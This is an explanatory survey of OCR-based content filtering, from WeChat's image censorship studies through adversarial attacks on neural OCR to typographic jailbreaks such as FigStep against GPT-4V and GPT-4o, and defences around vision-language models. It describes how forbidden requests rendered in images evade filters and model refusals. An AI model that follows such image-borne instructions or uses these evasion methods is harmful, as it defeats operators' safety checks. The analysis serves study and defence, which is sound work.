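In the threshold test, WeChat's filter caught text that an engine applying one threshold to the whole image would have lost, as Tesseract.js did. The filter therefore probably set the threshold separately for different areas, or did not reduce images to black and white at all.

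The researchers had less evidence that the filter assembled characters from fragments. It missed nearly all the images with broken characters, as the researchers expected from an engine that has to work out which pieces belong together. But a neural network with no separate step for joining pieces might also miss these images if it had never seen broken characters in training. The two images that the filter caught each contained 25 keyword combinations, so it had more chances to recognise one. They also used smaller type, which left fewer fragments in each character.

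Tencent's Cloud OCR read the broken characters more often in larger images. Citizen Lab suspected that the service shrank these images before reading them, which would bring the fragments closer together. If so, reading an image at more than one size might recover some of the text that WeChat missed.

The researchers designed the images to make particular steps of the filter fail, so none of these figures estimates how often WeChat missed text in ordinary posts. The researchers found that the filter could generally read text of varying legibility in a range of settings.

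### Slow OCR and a fast index of files

On Moments, an image with forbidden text was typically visible to others for 5 to 30 seconds before WeChat removed it, because OCR was too slow to finish before the image appeared. In Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users* (2018), Jeffrey Knockel argued that Tencent would not choose to pay for such expensive analysis, and that the fact that it did pointed to strong government pressure.

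Delays were a bigger problem in private and group chats, where the recipient expects a picture at once and may read it within seconds. The 2019 study found that WeChat dealt with this by keeping an index of file hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short code that can be calculated very quickly from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same code, but changing even one byte gives a completely different one. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are.

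When someone sent a picture, WeChat's server calculated its hash and looked it up in an index of hashes of forbidden pictures. If the hash was there, the server blocked the picture immediately. Otherwise it delivered the picture and put it in a queue for OCR and visual comparison. If either method found something forbidden, WeChat added the hash to the index, so the server blocked the same file the next time someone sent it.

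This works well when many people forward one file. If users send it 1,000 times, the first few copies may arrive while the analysis is running, and WeChat blocks the rest with almost no computation. But if 1,000 people each save the picture as a slightly different file, every version can get through once, even if OCR reads all of them perfectly. The spam signatures of the 2000s had the same limitation. WeChat's Android app sometimes reduced the problem by re-saving pictures before upload, which turned copies with the same pixels into identical files.

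Citizen Lab used a flaw in the hash function MD5 to identify the type of hash in WeChat's index. The flaw makes it possible to build two different files with the same hash. The researchers built such a pair from a banned picture of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel laureate who died in Chinese custody in 2017, and their group's logo. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo too. This showed that the index used MD5 and that the server did not look at a file's contents before blocking it.

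Entries could also stay in the index after the policy changed. In May 2019, WeChat blocked an old file of the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in one-to-one chat, but let new files of the same photograph through. Tencent had apparently taken the photograph off its list but kept the hashes of files that had matched it, so the index blocked an image that the slower filters would have allowed.

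Because sending a picture for the first time only added it to the index, the researchers had also drawn a wrong conclusion in earlier work. They had sent many pictures only once, seen them arrive, and concluded that WeChat filtered group chats less than Moments. When they tested again with this in mind, WeChat still blocked 111 of their pictures in at least one feature. It blocked 107 of these in both group chats and Moments, but only 36 in one-to-one chats. The gap between one-to-one and group chats came from separate lists, so it reflected Tencent's policy, not how well the filter read text.

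### The two systems since 2019

These findings are out of date, and WeChat had already changed by the end of 2019. Citizen Lab's *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) reports a test in which researchers made 60 new files of a forbidden cartoon and sent them to a group that included a Chinese account. WeChat blocked 49 of them immediately, although none had been in the index, so it could now check at least some new pictures before delivering them. But WeChat was already known to block this cartoon, so the test does not show that OCR had become fast enough to check new text before delivery.

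The researchers then sent another 60 files among accounts registered outside China before sending them to the group with the Chinese account, and WeChat blocked all 60. They concluded that WeChat was analysing images sent by international users, whose own chats it did not censor, and using the results to censor users in China. The last of these tests took place in January 2020, so they cannot show how WeChat reads images in 2026.

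Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had recently begun testing newer enforcement tools built on large language models. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the first deployment of more advanced AI systems. It is unclear whether Rosetta still supplies any of the text these systems process.

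## Adversarial images against neural OCR, 2018–2023

Spammers obscured their text by trial and error, and Citizen Lab had to probe WeChat's filter one step at a time. Neural OCR engines made a more direct method possible. A neural engine calculates its output from the pixels, so anyone who has its parameters can also calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to each pixel would affect that output. Engineers use gradients to train networks, but attackers can also use them to choose which pixels to alter to create an adversarial text image, in which the network misreads a word that people still read correctly.

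### Connectionist temporal classification

Engineers train a line recogniser on pictures of lines and the text in each one. Marking where every letter begins and ends would take far too long, and connectionist temporal classification (CTC) makes it unnecessary. CTC works with the kind of output that the neural Tesseract produces, a probability for each character or blank at every position. An alignment is a choice of one character or blank at each position, which the decoder then collapses into a text. A blank between double letters keeps them apart, since "tt" would otherwise merge into "t".

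Suppose a picture of the word "at" gives these probabilities at three positions:

| Position | a | t | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Five alignments yield "at": a-a-t, a-t-t, a-blank-t, blank-a-t and a-t-blank. The probability of each is the product of its three entries, for example 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256 for a-blank-t. The five add up to about 0.69. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum, so it is small when the network considers the text likely:

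CTC loss = −log(sum of the probabilities of all alignments that yield the text)

If someone alters the pixels so that the probabilities of "t" and blank at position 3 swap, the probability of "at" falls to about 0.28 and that of "a" rises to about 0.50. The engine then drops the "t" instead of replacing it with another letter.

### The attack as a trade-off

Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the loss for the correct text. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture to reduce the loss for a wrong text. It also has to keep the picture close to the original, so the usual form has two terms:

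minimise c × CTC loss(altered picture, wrong text) + (distance between altered and original picture)²

A larger c makes the wrong reading more likely but allows more visible damage. Yuan, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Adversarial Attack on Scene Text Recognition*, measured this trade-off by trying to make a network that reads single words cropped from photographs mistake each word for a common word of the same length. On one standard collection, they succeeded 99.9% of the time when they put little weight on keeping the picture intact, 88.6% with ten times that weight and 53.4% with a hundred times. The average change in the successful pictures fell from 3.57 to 1.75, then to 0.44, on their distance scale. Their own method, which adjusted the balance automatically, succeeded almost every time with far less computation.

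A line of text is harder to attack than a photograph of a single object. An image classifier returns one label from a fixed list, so the attacker has to change only that label. A line recogniser returns a string, so an attacker who wants a specific wrong text has to get its length and every character right. The network's output for each letter also depends on the neighbouring letters. Song and Shmatikov point out that changes which turn "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally". An attacker therefore can't paste a ready-made altered word into a new document, and has to calculate the changes again for each line.

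These obstacles matter most to an attacker who wants the OCR to output a particular wrong text. An attacker can get past a keyword list if the OCR misreads the listed word in any way. Most of the experiments measured the harder goal of producing a chosen text, so their success rates may understate the risk to a filter.

### Antonyms in Tesseract

Song and Shmatikov had full access to the neural version of Tesseract. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and rendered the words in 16 fonts and styles. Tesseract read nearly all the unaltered words correctly. After the researchers altered the images, Tesseract returned the antonym for at least 90% of the words in 14 of the 16 styles. The lowest rate was 79%, in regular Courier.

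They then altered whole pages from Hillary Clinton's published emails. In one, Tesseract read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, which reversed a statement about American troops in Afghanistan. In another, it read "Tuesday, May 19" as "Thursday, May 21". Many documents contain a suitable word to alter. Even this short list of antonyms had a match in 2,207 of the 7,945 emails.

The experiments on text classifiers more closely resemble content moderation. For each film review, Song and Shmatikov searched for small spelling changes that would flip a classifier's label between positive and negative. On IMDB reviews, replacing 1–2% of the words was enough to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label to below 1%. They then made images of the reviews that Tesseract would misread with those changes. The classifiers' accuracy on the transcripts fell from 100% to 5% for Rotten Tomatoes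 reviews and to 0% for IMDB reviews.

The researchers used only reviews for which the word changes had already worked as typed text, so those figures do not estimate how often the attack would work on an arbitrary review. The attack can succeed even when the transcript differs from what the attacker intended. For IMDB, Tesseract returned the intended wording about 89% of the time, yet the classifier failed on every review. Tesseract introduced the errors, but the researchers had chosen them by studying the classifier. Without access to it, they would have had to guess which words affected its output.

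The attack mostly failed when the altered images were printed and scanned. Changes large enough to survive scanning made the image so noisy that Tesseract usually rejected it. The paper's one printed example, in which Tesseract read "superiority" as "inferiority", needed about five times as much change as a digital one. Song and Shmatikov wanted Tesseract to return a particular word, so they counted a rejection as a failed attack. But a rejected image gives an empty transcript, which is enough to get past some filters.

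### Watermarks

Noise that is hard to notice in a colour photograph stands out on white paper. In *Attacking Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Systems with Adversarial Watermarks*, Chen and Xu (2020) therefore confined their changes to the shape of a watermark, which readers are used to ignoring. They attacked a Chinese line recogniser with a 5,989-character vocabulary and 98.3% accuracy on its validation images. In each of 158 sentences, they tried to make it misread one character as a similar-looking one with the opposite meaning.

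Noise anywhere in the image produced the intended character in 92.4% of the sentences, while noise confined to the watermark did so in 60.8%. Noise confined to the edges of the letters, where it looked like poor printing, succeeded in 87.3%. The watermark always sat in the middle of the image, which probably made the watermark attacks weaker than they could have been.

In a follow-up, *FAWA*, Chen, Sun and Xu (2020) placed the watermark over the word they wanted to change. They attacked the open-source engine Calamari on English text and obtained the intended output every time. When they moved the watermark beside the target letter, the success rate fell below 50% in four of the five fonts. Deleting a letter took less change than replacing or inserting one, because the engine tends to treat an unclear letter as a blank, which CTC then removes.

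Both papers also tested plain watermarks with no calculated noise, and these results may matter more for ordinary filters. Under a plain watermark, the Chinese recogniser misread 37.9% of the sentences and Tesseract misread 17.1%. Calamari read every clean image correctly, but its accuracy with a watermark dropped to between 53% and 77% in four fonts and to 7% in Courier, which has thin strokes. Many people watermark their photos for honest reasons, so a filter may miss text that nobody tried to hide.

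Chen and colleagues also reversed their method to calculate watermarks that made the correct text more likely. With these watermarks, Calamari's accuracy returned to 100% in all five fonts. This could help a company that stamps "confidential" on its own documents, but the operator of a moderation filter doesn't control the watermarks in incoming images.

### Accents added to typed text

Typed text can contain invisible characters, or letters from another alphabet that look like Latin ones, which confuse a text classifier without changing what people see. Some filters defend against this by rendering the text as an image and running OCR on it, so that the classifier gets what a reader would see.

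Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, attacked this defence with combining marks, which are separate Unicode characters that add an accent to the letter before them. They used at most five per text. TrOCR, a neural OCR model from Microsoft, read the text, and IBM's toxic comment classifier then classified the output. The share of comments classified correctly fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. Two marks were enough to bring it below 50%.

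The attack used an evolutionary search that made random variants, kept those that lowered the classifier's score for the right answer, and combined them over several rounds. It needed the classifier's scores but not its parameters or gradients.

Boucher and colleagues also tested whether people could still read the text. In a survey with 194 usable responses, they showed 12 altered sentences, half of which the filter had classified wrongly. On those six, 94% to 99% of respondents gave the right answer. Three of the six were insults that the filter missed and three were harmless remarks that it flagged, so the marks can cause false alarms as well as misses. They chose short, fairly mild sentences by hand, and longer or subtler ones might have been harder for people too.

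For typed text, deleting combining marks before rendering the image fixes the problem completely. This suits languages in which the marks do not carry basic meaning. It does not help with uploaded images, where the accents are already pixels and cannot be deleted as separate characters.

### Transfer between engines

An attacker who lacks access to a filter's OCR engine might prepare images on another engine and hope that they work on both. Song and Shmatikov's images did not cause the same errors in the older Tesseract, which cuts lines into letters, or in OCRopus, which uses a neural network but first converts the image to black and white. That conversion removed almost all of the adversarial changes.

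Chen and Xu also gave Tesseract the images they had made for the Chinese recogniser. About one in five of the images without a visible watermark under the noise produced the intended character, and none of those with a watermark did. Tesseract still misread between 84% and 100% of the images in some way. Images made to fool one engine therefore often cause errors in another, but rarely the intended ones. Chen and Xu could not tell whether the noise disturbed features that both engines rely on or whether Tesseract is simply inaccurate on noisy images.

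Converting images to black and white does not fully protect OCR from adversarial changes. In *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*, Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) attacked Tesseract with black-and-white images, where a pixel can only flip from one colour to the other. They used only the engine's confidence scores and had no access to its parameters. In many cases, flipping one pixel made Tesseract read a word as a different English word. They also proved that some simple classifiers can withstand many flipped pixels, so the weakness isn't inherent in black-and-white images, but those classifiers were mathematical constructions, not working OCR engines.

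### What the attacks mean for a filter in front of a VLM

None of these experiments tested the altered images on a VLM as well as the OCR engine, so they do not measure the reading gap. They provide only uneven evidence that people could still read the text. Boucher and colleagues ran a survey, while Song and Shmatikov, like Chen and Xu, relied mainly on how little the image had changed.

An adversarial image made for one OCR engine might not fool another. The researchers treated this poor transfer as a limitation of their attacks, but it makes the gap between filter and VLM more likely, because the VLM may still read text that the filter's engine misses. Models that read images directly can also be fooled. Boucher and colleagues attacked a translation model that reads pictures of text without an OCR step, and its score on a standard measure of translation quality fell from 57.9 to 24.5.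 They searched for changes specific to that model, so the result does not show that one picture would fool both it and an OCR engine.

The other large uncertainty is how much access an attacker has to the OCR system. Gradient-based attacks are realistic against Tesseract or any other engine whose parameters are public, but much less so against a private system like Facebook's Rosetta. Score-based attacks need an engine or classifier that outputs scores, and the search in *When Vision Fails* tried a few hundred variants of each text. WeChat users could see only whether the filter had made a picture disappear. Even a full transcript may not be enough. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only its output text, and none of the nine pages in their pilot met their threshold for success. An operator can also make a long search harder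 by limiting repeated attempts.

### Defences

Platforms routinely shrink and compress uploads, which can erase small changes before OCR begins. Chen and Xu tested compression and several other treatments on their images. For each treatment, the table gives the share of images that still produced the intended wrong text and the share that the recogniser misread in any way.

| Treatment before OCR | Noise over the whole image: intended error / any error | Noise inside a watermark: intended error / any error |
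|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% / 93.7% | 60.8% / 61.4% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 38.6% / 69.0% | 46.2% / 55.1% |
| Light averaging blur | 44.3% / 62.7% | 47.5% / 51.3% |
| Median blur | 2.5% / 99.4% | 1.3% / 98.7% |
| Random black and white specks | 4.4% / 99.4% | 3.2% / 98.1% |
| Filling in the watermark area from nearby pixels | not tested | 0% / 100% |

The last three treatments are the worst in the table for a filter because they ruined the text along with the noise, although they look excellent for stopping an attacker from choosing the transcript. Filling in the watermark area removed so much of the lettering that people could no longer read it either. Compression and light blur helped, but the recogniser still misread more than half of the images. An attacker who expects such treatment can also allow for it, as Song and Shmatikov did for scaling when they made their printed example.

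A filter could also use a second, different engine, which could catch some images that only the first misreads. Cheque-reading software similarly uses one model to read the amount in figures and another to read it in words, and flags the cheque if the two amounts differ. Balkanski and colleagues nevertheless produced cheques on which both models returned the same wrong amount. A filter would be easier to defeat in one respect, because an attacker only needs both engines to miss the forbidden word, not to misread it as the same thing. However, the filter could send an image to a person whenever the two transcripts differ.

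Adversarial training adds altered images with their correct text to the engine's training data. Generating these images is slow, and Yuan and colleagues proposed their faster attack partly to speed this up. Song and Shmatikov doubted that adversarial training would work as well for OCR as for photographs. An OCR engine can return any string of characters, so no training set can cover every possible error. Two nearly identical pictures can also show different words, like "hire" and "fire", and an engine that learns to ignore small differences may confuse them. Boucher and colleagues recommended adversarial training only where deleting the marks would damage the text. They warned that an engine trained this way may start to recognise characters that people can no longer make out, which could lead a moderation filter to block an image for words that no one can see.

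## OCR screening in front of GPT-4V and its first tests, 2023–2024

In the systems described so far, text that OCR missed reached a person, who might read an advertisement or a banned political phrase. When the image goes to a VLM, the missed text can also be an instruction that the model may follow.

Suppose a member of the gardening forum uploads a photo of a card that reads "Write an advertisement for my plant sale". If the filter misses the words and the assistant obeys them, the forum's own software produces the forbidden advertisement. The harm comes from the assistant's answer, even if no other member ever sees the card.

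Evading an OCR filter in front of GPT-4V is easier in some ways than evading an image-spam filter was in 2006. A spammer had to keep the text attractive enough for customers to read, but only the model has to read an instruction sent to GPT-4V. Users also see the answer and can try again at once. However, the operator has two more chances to stop the request. The model may read the instruction and refuse it, and a text classifier can check the answer before the user sees it. The classifier needs no OCR because the model answers in ordinary text.

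### OpenAI's OCR tool and refusal tests

OpenAI faced this problem in September 2023, when it released GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. ChatGPT users had already shared many jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI converted a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they would work as images.

OpenAI put a two-stage filter in front of GPT-4V, much like the one the Cagliari group had built for spam in 2006. The filter ran each image through an OCR tool and then calculated moderation scores for the transcript, in addition to checking the typed prompt. OpenAI called this "one mitigation" and also trained the model to refuse more requests. Some of the training examples replaced the most harmful phrases of a request with pictures, so an OCR tool would have found no text there to check. After this training, the model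 refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice in internal tests.

OpenAI did not explain what happened when a transcript got a high moderation score. The system may have blocked the request at once or only flagged it for later action, which is how the company used its existing classifiers on typed prompts and answers. An outsider who gets a harmful answer from GPT-4V therefore can't conclude that the OCR tool missed the text, because the tool may have read it correctly without stopping the model.

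OpenAI also took screenshots of a dataset of text requests that the model should refuse. The company reports that GPT-4V and its refusal system together met the internal target of refusing 100% of them. This is good evidence that a screenshot of a known forbidden request did not get past the launch version.

The 100% combined refusal rate is much weaker evidence about the OCR tool alone. If the model alone refused every request, the combined rate would be 100% even if the tool had read no text. OpenAI did not publish separate rates for the model and the tool, or the number of screenshots. A system that fails about 10% of the time would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of showing no failures in 30 screenshots, as would a system that fails 1% of the time in 300 screenshots.

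The published result also does not cover text altered to defeat OCR, which was the main problem in the spam and CAPTCHA years. It does not cover harmless screenshots either, so a system that refused to discuss any screenshot would score 100% on this test, even though it could not help a user who sent a screenshot of an error message.

### An OCR-based filter on the FigStep images

In *FigStep*, first posted in November 2023, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known outside test of text in images from this period. They wrote forbidden requests into images in plain, legible type and added a harmless typed prompt. The requests covered ten topics, including malware, fraud and hate speech.

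The researchers measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model ends up fulfilling. People judged the answers, and a request counted as a success if any of five attempts produced a prohibited answer. The average ASR was 82.5% on six open VLMs with no filter in front of them, compared with 44.8% when the researchers typed the questions.

Since these models had no filter, the increase came entirely from the models' own behaviour. Gong and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. In MiniGPT4, an open VLM, harmless and forbidden questions produced clearly different patterns of activity when typed, but overlapping patterns when shown as images. The model had learned to recognise forbidden requests in typed text, but much of that training did not carry over to text in images.

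The form of the request also mattered. When the researchers wrote the original question into an image and asked the model to answer it, the attack success rate on three of the models was 0%, 4% and 26%. With FigStep's wording, it was between 82% and 92%. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4V refused plain screenshots of forbidden requests. It also means that rewording a request can greatly increase a model's compliance even if OCR reads both versions equally well.

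The researchers then tested an OCR-based filter outside any VLM. They ran EasyOCR on the FigStep images, reported an average detection rate of 88.98%, and passed the extracted text to two classifiers. Llama-2, a small chat model from Meta, flagged only 40% of the text as harmful, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%.

If the detection rate is the share of images that EasyOCR read, and the classifiers' rates apply to those images, the results for 100 images are roughly as follows:

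| | Llama-2 as classifier | OpenAI's moderation tool |
|---|---|---|
| Caught | 36 | 27 |
| Missed at the reading stage | 11 | 11 |
| Missed at the classification stage | 53 | 62 |

With Llama-2, perfect OCR would raise the number caught from 36 to 40, while a perfect classifier would raise it to 89. The filter's main weakness on these images was therefore in classifying the text, as in the Cagliari group's first spam study.

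The exact split is uncertain because the detection rate may instead be the average share of text that EasyOCR recovered from each image. That would explain why 88.98% does not correspond to a whole number of images in a test set of 50 or 500. If so, EasyOCR may have transcribed more than 11 images incorrectly, and those errors may have caused some of the classifiers' misses. Running the classifiers on the true text would have shown how many misses were due to transcription errors, but the researchers do not report doing this.

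The classifiers may not have been designed to flag some of the questions they missed. Three of the ten topics were legal, financial and health advice, and a question about whether to sell a share contains nothing harmful by a general classifier's standards. OpenAI's usage rules at the time restricted such advice, but the moderation tool may not have been built to detect it. Llama-2 was also a general chat model, unlike the later moderation models, some of which accept images as input. The 30% and 40% rates probably understate how well a filter could do with a classifier built for the operator's rules.

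Gong and colleagues also tried two defences that did not use OCR. An instruction to check the image for harmful text before answering reduced the ASR from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, another open VLM, but the rate stayed at 92% on LLaVA, a third. Adding visible noise to the images reduced the ASR by at most 6 points, because the large, clear type remained readable, and the models answered slightly fewer ordinary questions correctly. They concluded that the lasting fix was to train models to refuse forbidden requests in images as reliably as in typed text.

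### What the attack rates reveal about the filter

Gong and colleagues then attacked OpenAI's models with a smaller set of 50 questions. On GPT-4V, the attack success rate was 18% for typed questions, 34% for plain text images, and 52% and 70% for two variants meant to avoid OCR screening. On GPT-4o, released in 2024, the corresponding rates were 28%, 48%, 56% and 62%. They took this as evidence that OCR screening had weakened the plain attack and that the variants had evaded it.

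That explanation is plausible, but the researchers could see only the models' answers. They had no access to the filter's transcripts or moderation scores. Leaving aside any check on the answer, and assuming that the filter blocks what it flags, an attack succeeds only if the request gets past the filter and the model then fulfils it:

ASR = share of requests that pass the filter × share of those that the model fulfils

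An ASR of 34% could mean that the filter stopped nothing and the model fulfilled 34% of the requests, or that the filter let 40% through and the model fulfilled 85% of those. Similarly, the ASR could have risen to 52% because the model complied more often while the filter stayed the same, or because the filter let 61% through and the model still fulfilled 85% of those. Distinguishing the filter's misses from the model's compliance would take a test that records the result of each stage separately.

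Some indirect evidence suggests that the filter played a part. The variant with the 52% rate was meant to make OCR miss the text. On three open models with no filter, it worked 4 to 12 percentage points less well than the plain images, according to an automated judge, but on GPT-4V it worked 18 points better. Something in OpenAI's system therefore seems to have reacted to the plain images but not to the altered ones.

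The OCR tool is an obvious possible explanation, but not the only one. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4V to refuse forbidden requests that involved images, and the model may have recognised them more easily in plain type. Gong and colleagues do not report running EasyOCR on the altered images, so it is unclear how much of the text even that engine would have missed.

The variant with the 70% rate is a poor test of character recognition. It was designed to give the classifier fragments of text that look harmless one at a time, so the filter could fail even if OCR read every character correctly. Better OCR would not fix this, but a filter that checked all the text in a request together might, if the classifier recognised what the combined text meant. The open models could not process this variant, so there is no unfiltered result for comparison.

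### Numbers of attempts

An ASR also depends on how many times the attacker tries. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gong and colleagues usually made five attempts per question, but they made ten with the plain images on GPT-4V. They do not give a separate number for the typed questions. If it was also five, the extra attempts could explain the whole difference between typed questions and plain images. A success rate of 4% per attempt gives about 18% after five attempts and 34% after ten, matching the rates they reported for typed questions and plain images.

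Real questions differ in difficulty, so repeated attempts usually help less than the formula predicts. On LLaVA, for example, the ASR was 82% with one attempt per image and only 94% with ten. Still, the gap between 18% and 34% is not reliable evidence that GPT-4V was more likely to follow text in plain images than typed text.

The comparison between the plain images and the fragment variant is more reliable. The researchers made five attempts per question with the variant, apparently with each of two typed prompts, so at most ten in total. A larger number of attempts therefore cannot explain the rise from 34% to 70%, or from 17 to 35 successes on 50 questions. The difference between 48% and 56% on GPT-4o is only four questions and could easily be chance.

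Gong and colleagues also assumed that GPT-4o, like GPT-4V, had an OCR tool screening its images. OpenAI described that tool in its documentation for GPT-4V, before GPT-4o existed. The GPT-4o results would look much the same if its system had screened images in some other way.

### Independent tests and their judges

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) got much lower rates with the plain FigStep images in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, which tested the attack with 1,445 harmful questions. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, classed only one answer as harmful (0.07%). A search for refusal phrases such as "I cannot", which counted every answer without one as a successful attack, gave a rate of 8.73%. For typed questions the rates were 0.00% and 9.11%, so the images made almost no difference.

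Chen, Han and colleagues counted successful answers as a share of all queries, while Gong and colleagues counted a question as a success if any of several attempts worked. Applying the formula to the single-attempt results would give a ten-attempt ASR of about 0.7% when Llama Guard is the judge and 60% when the phrase search is. Gong and colleagues' 34% lies between these figures. The choice of judge can therefore affect the ASR more than whether the filter works.

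The phrase search can easily overstate the attack success rate (ASR). If a model misunderstands the picture and describes its colours, the search counts the answer as a success because the model did not refuse. On Fuyu, an open VLM, the search gave the attack an ASR of 100%, while Llama Guard classified only 34.9% of the answers as harmful. Llama Guard can also miss harmful answers. In Gong and colleagues' own tests, an automated judge gave rates 18 to 20 percentage points below those of the human reviewers.

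In *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (June 2024), Ying, Liu and colleagues tested both OpenAI models on Gong and colleagues' full set of images and compared four judges. The table shows their results averaged over the ten topics.

| Judge of the answers | ASR on GPT-4V | ASR on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 25.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama Guard | 0.4% | 6.6% |
| ChatGPT | 9.2% | 20.2% |
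| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 24.0% |

Ying and colleagues considered GPT-4o the most accurate judge because it was given both the request and the answer. With GPT-4o as judge, typed questions had an average attack success rate of 14.6% on GPT-4V and 16.2% on GPT-4o. The images roughly halved the rate on GPT-4V, and reduced it from 40% to 6% for questions about illegal activity.

They called the attack largely ineffective against both models, but their results support this only for GPT-4V. On GPT-4o, the average rose from 16.2% to 24.0%, and the rate rose from 14% to 48% for malware, from 12% to 48% for fraud and from 2% to 34% for health advice. The average understates how serious the weakness is on these three topics, partly because it includes legal and financial questions, on which the attack hardly worked.

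*MultiTrust* (2024), a broad benchmark for VLMs, includes a test modelled on OpenAI's screenshots, with 600 pairs of images and prompts. GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 refused far more often than the other models, but most of the advanced models were worse at recognising a harmful request when it was in the image. Like the other outside tests, this one measured the final answers, so GPT-4V's high refusal rate could come from OpenAI's filter, the model's training or both.

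### Changes in OpenAI's defences

The tests also took place at different times, and OpenAI could change its defences without announcing it. Gong and colleagues had reported their attack to OpenAI before submitting their paper. Ying and colleagues acknowledged that the attack might have worked when it was first published, but suspected that OpenAI had since learned to recognise the typed prompt that usually accompanied the FigStep images. If so, an ordinary text filter stopped the attack, and the low ASR on GPT-4V is no evidence that OCR had improved.

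A filter that recognised the typed prompt would explain why images lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4V, but it does not easily explain why images raised the rate on GPT-4o, unless OpenAI protected the two models differently. Both models are now outdated, and their success rates do not describe the systems of 2026.

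## Moderation models that take the image itself, 2024–2026

Gong and colleagues wanted developers to train VLMs to refuse forbidden requests in images. Most companies that build on a VLM cannot retrain it, so they have to fix the checks around it. They can add a stronger or second OCR engine, have the protected VLM transcribe the image and filter that transcript, use a classifier that takes the image itself as input, or check the model's answer. Better transcripts help only with misses where OCR failed to read the text correctly, which were probably a minority of the misses on the FigStep images.

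Filtering images by their OCR text is simple and cheap, but the method needs fixing. Microsoft describes organisations that run OCR on images before sending them to a VLM such as GPT-4V, and pass the text to their own moderation systems. If the text fails moderation, the image never reaches the VLM, which also saves the price of the call.

### A second OCR engine

The filter sends the image to two engines at once and checks both transcripts. If it blocks the image when either transcript breaks a rule, it can catch the painted board from the gardening example when one engine returns "PIANT SAE" but the other returns "PLANT SALE SATURDAY".

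The benefit of a second OCR engine depends on how often both engines misread the same image. If each engine misses the text in 10 of 100 forbidden images, and the misses are independent, both will miss about 1 of the same images, but if they miss the same 10, the second engine adds nothing. For example, two engines that convert images to greyscale can both lose coloured text on a background of equal brightness. An operator should count the images that both engines miss before paying for the second, and look for one that prepares images differently.

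Retraining the existing OCR engine can be a better choice if the operator knows what it misreads. Training on blurred text helped both of Vatsi and colleagues' pipelines, but it may not help with arched lettering or faint chalk.

A second engine roughly doubles the computation for OCR. If the engines run in parallel, the delay is that of the slower one. A second engine can also increase false positives. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless images from each engine's transcript, a filter that blocks on either flag will block between 2% and 4% of them. The rate will probably be near the lower end, because the two transcripts contain mostly the same words.

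Having a person review every image whose OCR transcripts differ would cost much more, because leaves and brickwork make OCR engines return random characters, and two engines rarely return the same ones.

### Transcription by the protected model

In this approach, the operator calls the VLM twice. The first call is only to transcribe the text in the image, which a text filter then checks. If the text passes, the operator sends the image again with the user's question. Because the same model reads the image at the same size both times, the filter should receive nearly all the text that the model could act on, including lettering that a conventional OCR engine would miss.

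Some of the gap can remain, because copying text and answering a question are different tasks. The model may leave a background sign out of its transcript but still use it to answer a question about the sign. Lee and colleagues also found that VLMs sometimes corrected misspelt words when copying them. This usually helps a keyword filter, because its list contains the ordinary spelling, but the filter misses a forbidden word if the model "corrects" it to a harmless one.

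Instructions in an image can also stop the model from copying the text. When the operator asks the model to copy a card that reads "Write an advertisement for my plant sale", the model might write the advertisement instead, which the filter would probably catch. But if the model refuses to copy a forbidden request, the transcript contains only an apology, which the filter lets through. The operator's software should therefore treat a refusal as a failed check and hold the image.

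The delay grows with the amount of text in the image because the model writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 100 tokens per second, the seven words on the card take about a tenth of a second. A page of 500 words, or roughly 670 tokens, takes nearly seven seconds, and the model can't start its answer until the transcript is finished. The model also processes the image twice unless the software can reuse the result of the first call.

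An operator can avoid the second call by asking for the transcript and the answer together, then holding back the answer until the filter has checked the transcript. This saves computation on permitted requests but wastes the computation used to answer blocked ones.

Detecting more text can also cause false alarms. A VLM may transcribe a distant poster that a conventional OCR engine might overlook, and the filter may then block a photo of tomatoes because of a word on the poster behind them.

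### Classifiers that look at the image

An image-native moderation model receives the image, usually with the typed prompt, and returns a verdict without using a separate transcript of the image's text. Meta released one in November 2024, which Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) describe in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*. They started with a general VLM with 11 billion parameters and trained it on 22,500 labelled pairs of prompts and images, and on about 40,000 examples that also included a model's answer.

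For each check, the classifier receives a list of forbidden categories, the conversation with its image, and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the model's answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the violated categories. This takes only a few tokens, however much text the image contains, so it should usually be faster than a full transcription. During training, the researchers randomly dropped categories that an example did not violate and renumbered the rest, so that the classifier would learn to apply whatever list it received.

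A moderation model that takes the image itself can catch a violent photograph with no words in it, or a meme whose caption is insulting only next to the picture. Its main disadvantage is that it leaves no transcript, so after a miss the operator cannot tell whether the model misread the words or read them correctly and classified them as harmless. If the model flags the same words when they are submitted as typed text, that suggests it misread them in the image.

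Models that take the image itself also lose small print. Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales a picture to fit four 560-by-560-pixel tiles, so a square photo keeps at most 1,120 pixels on each side.

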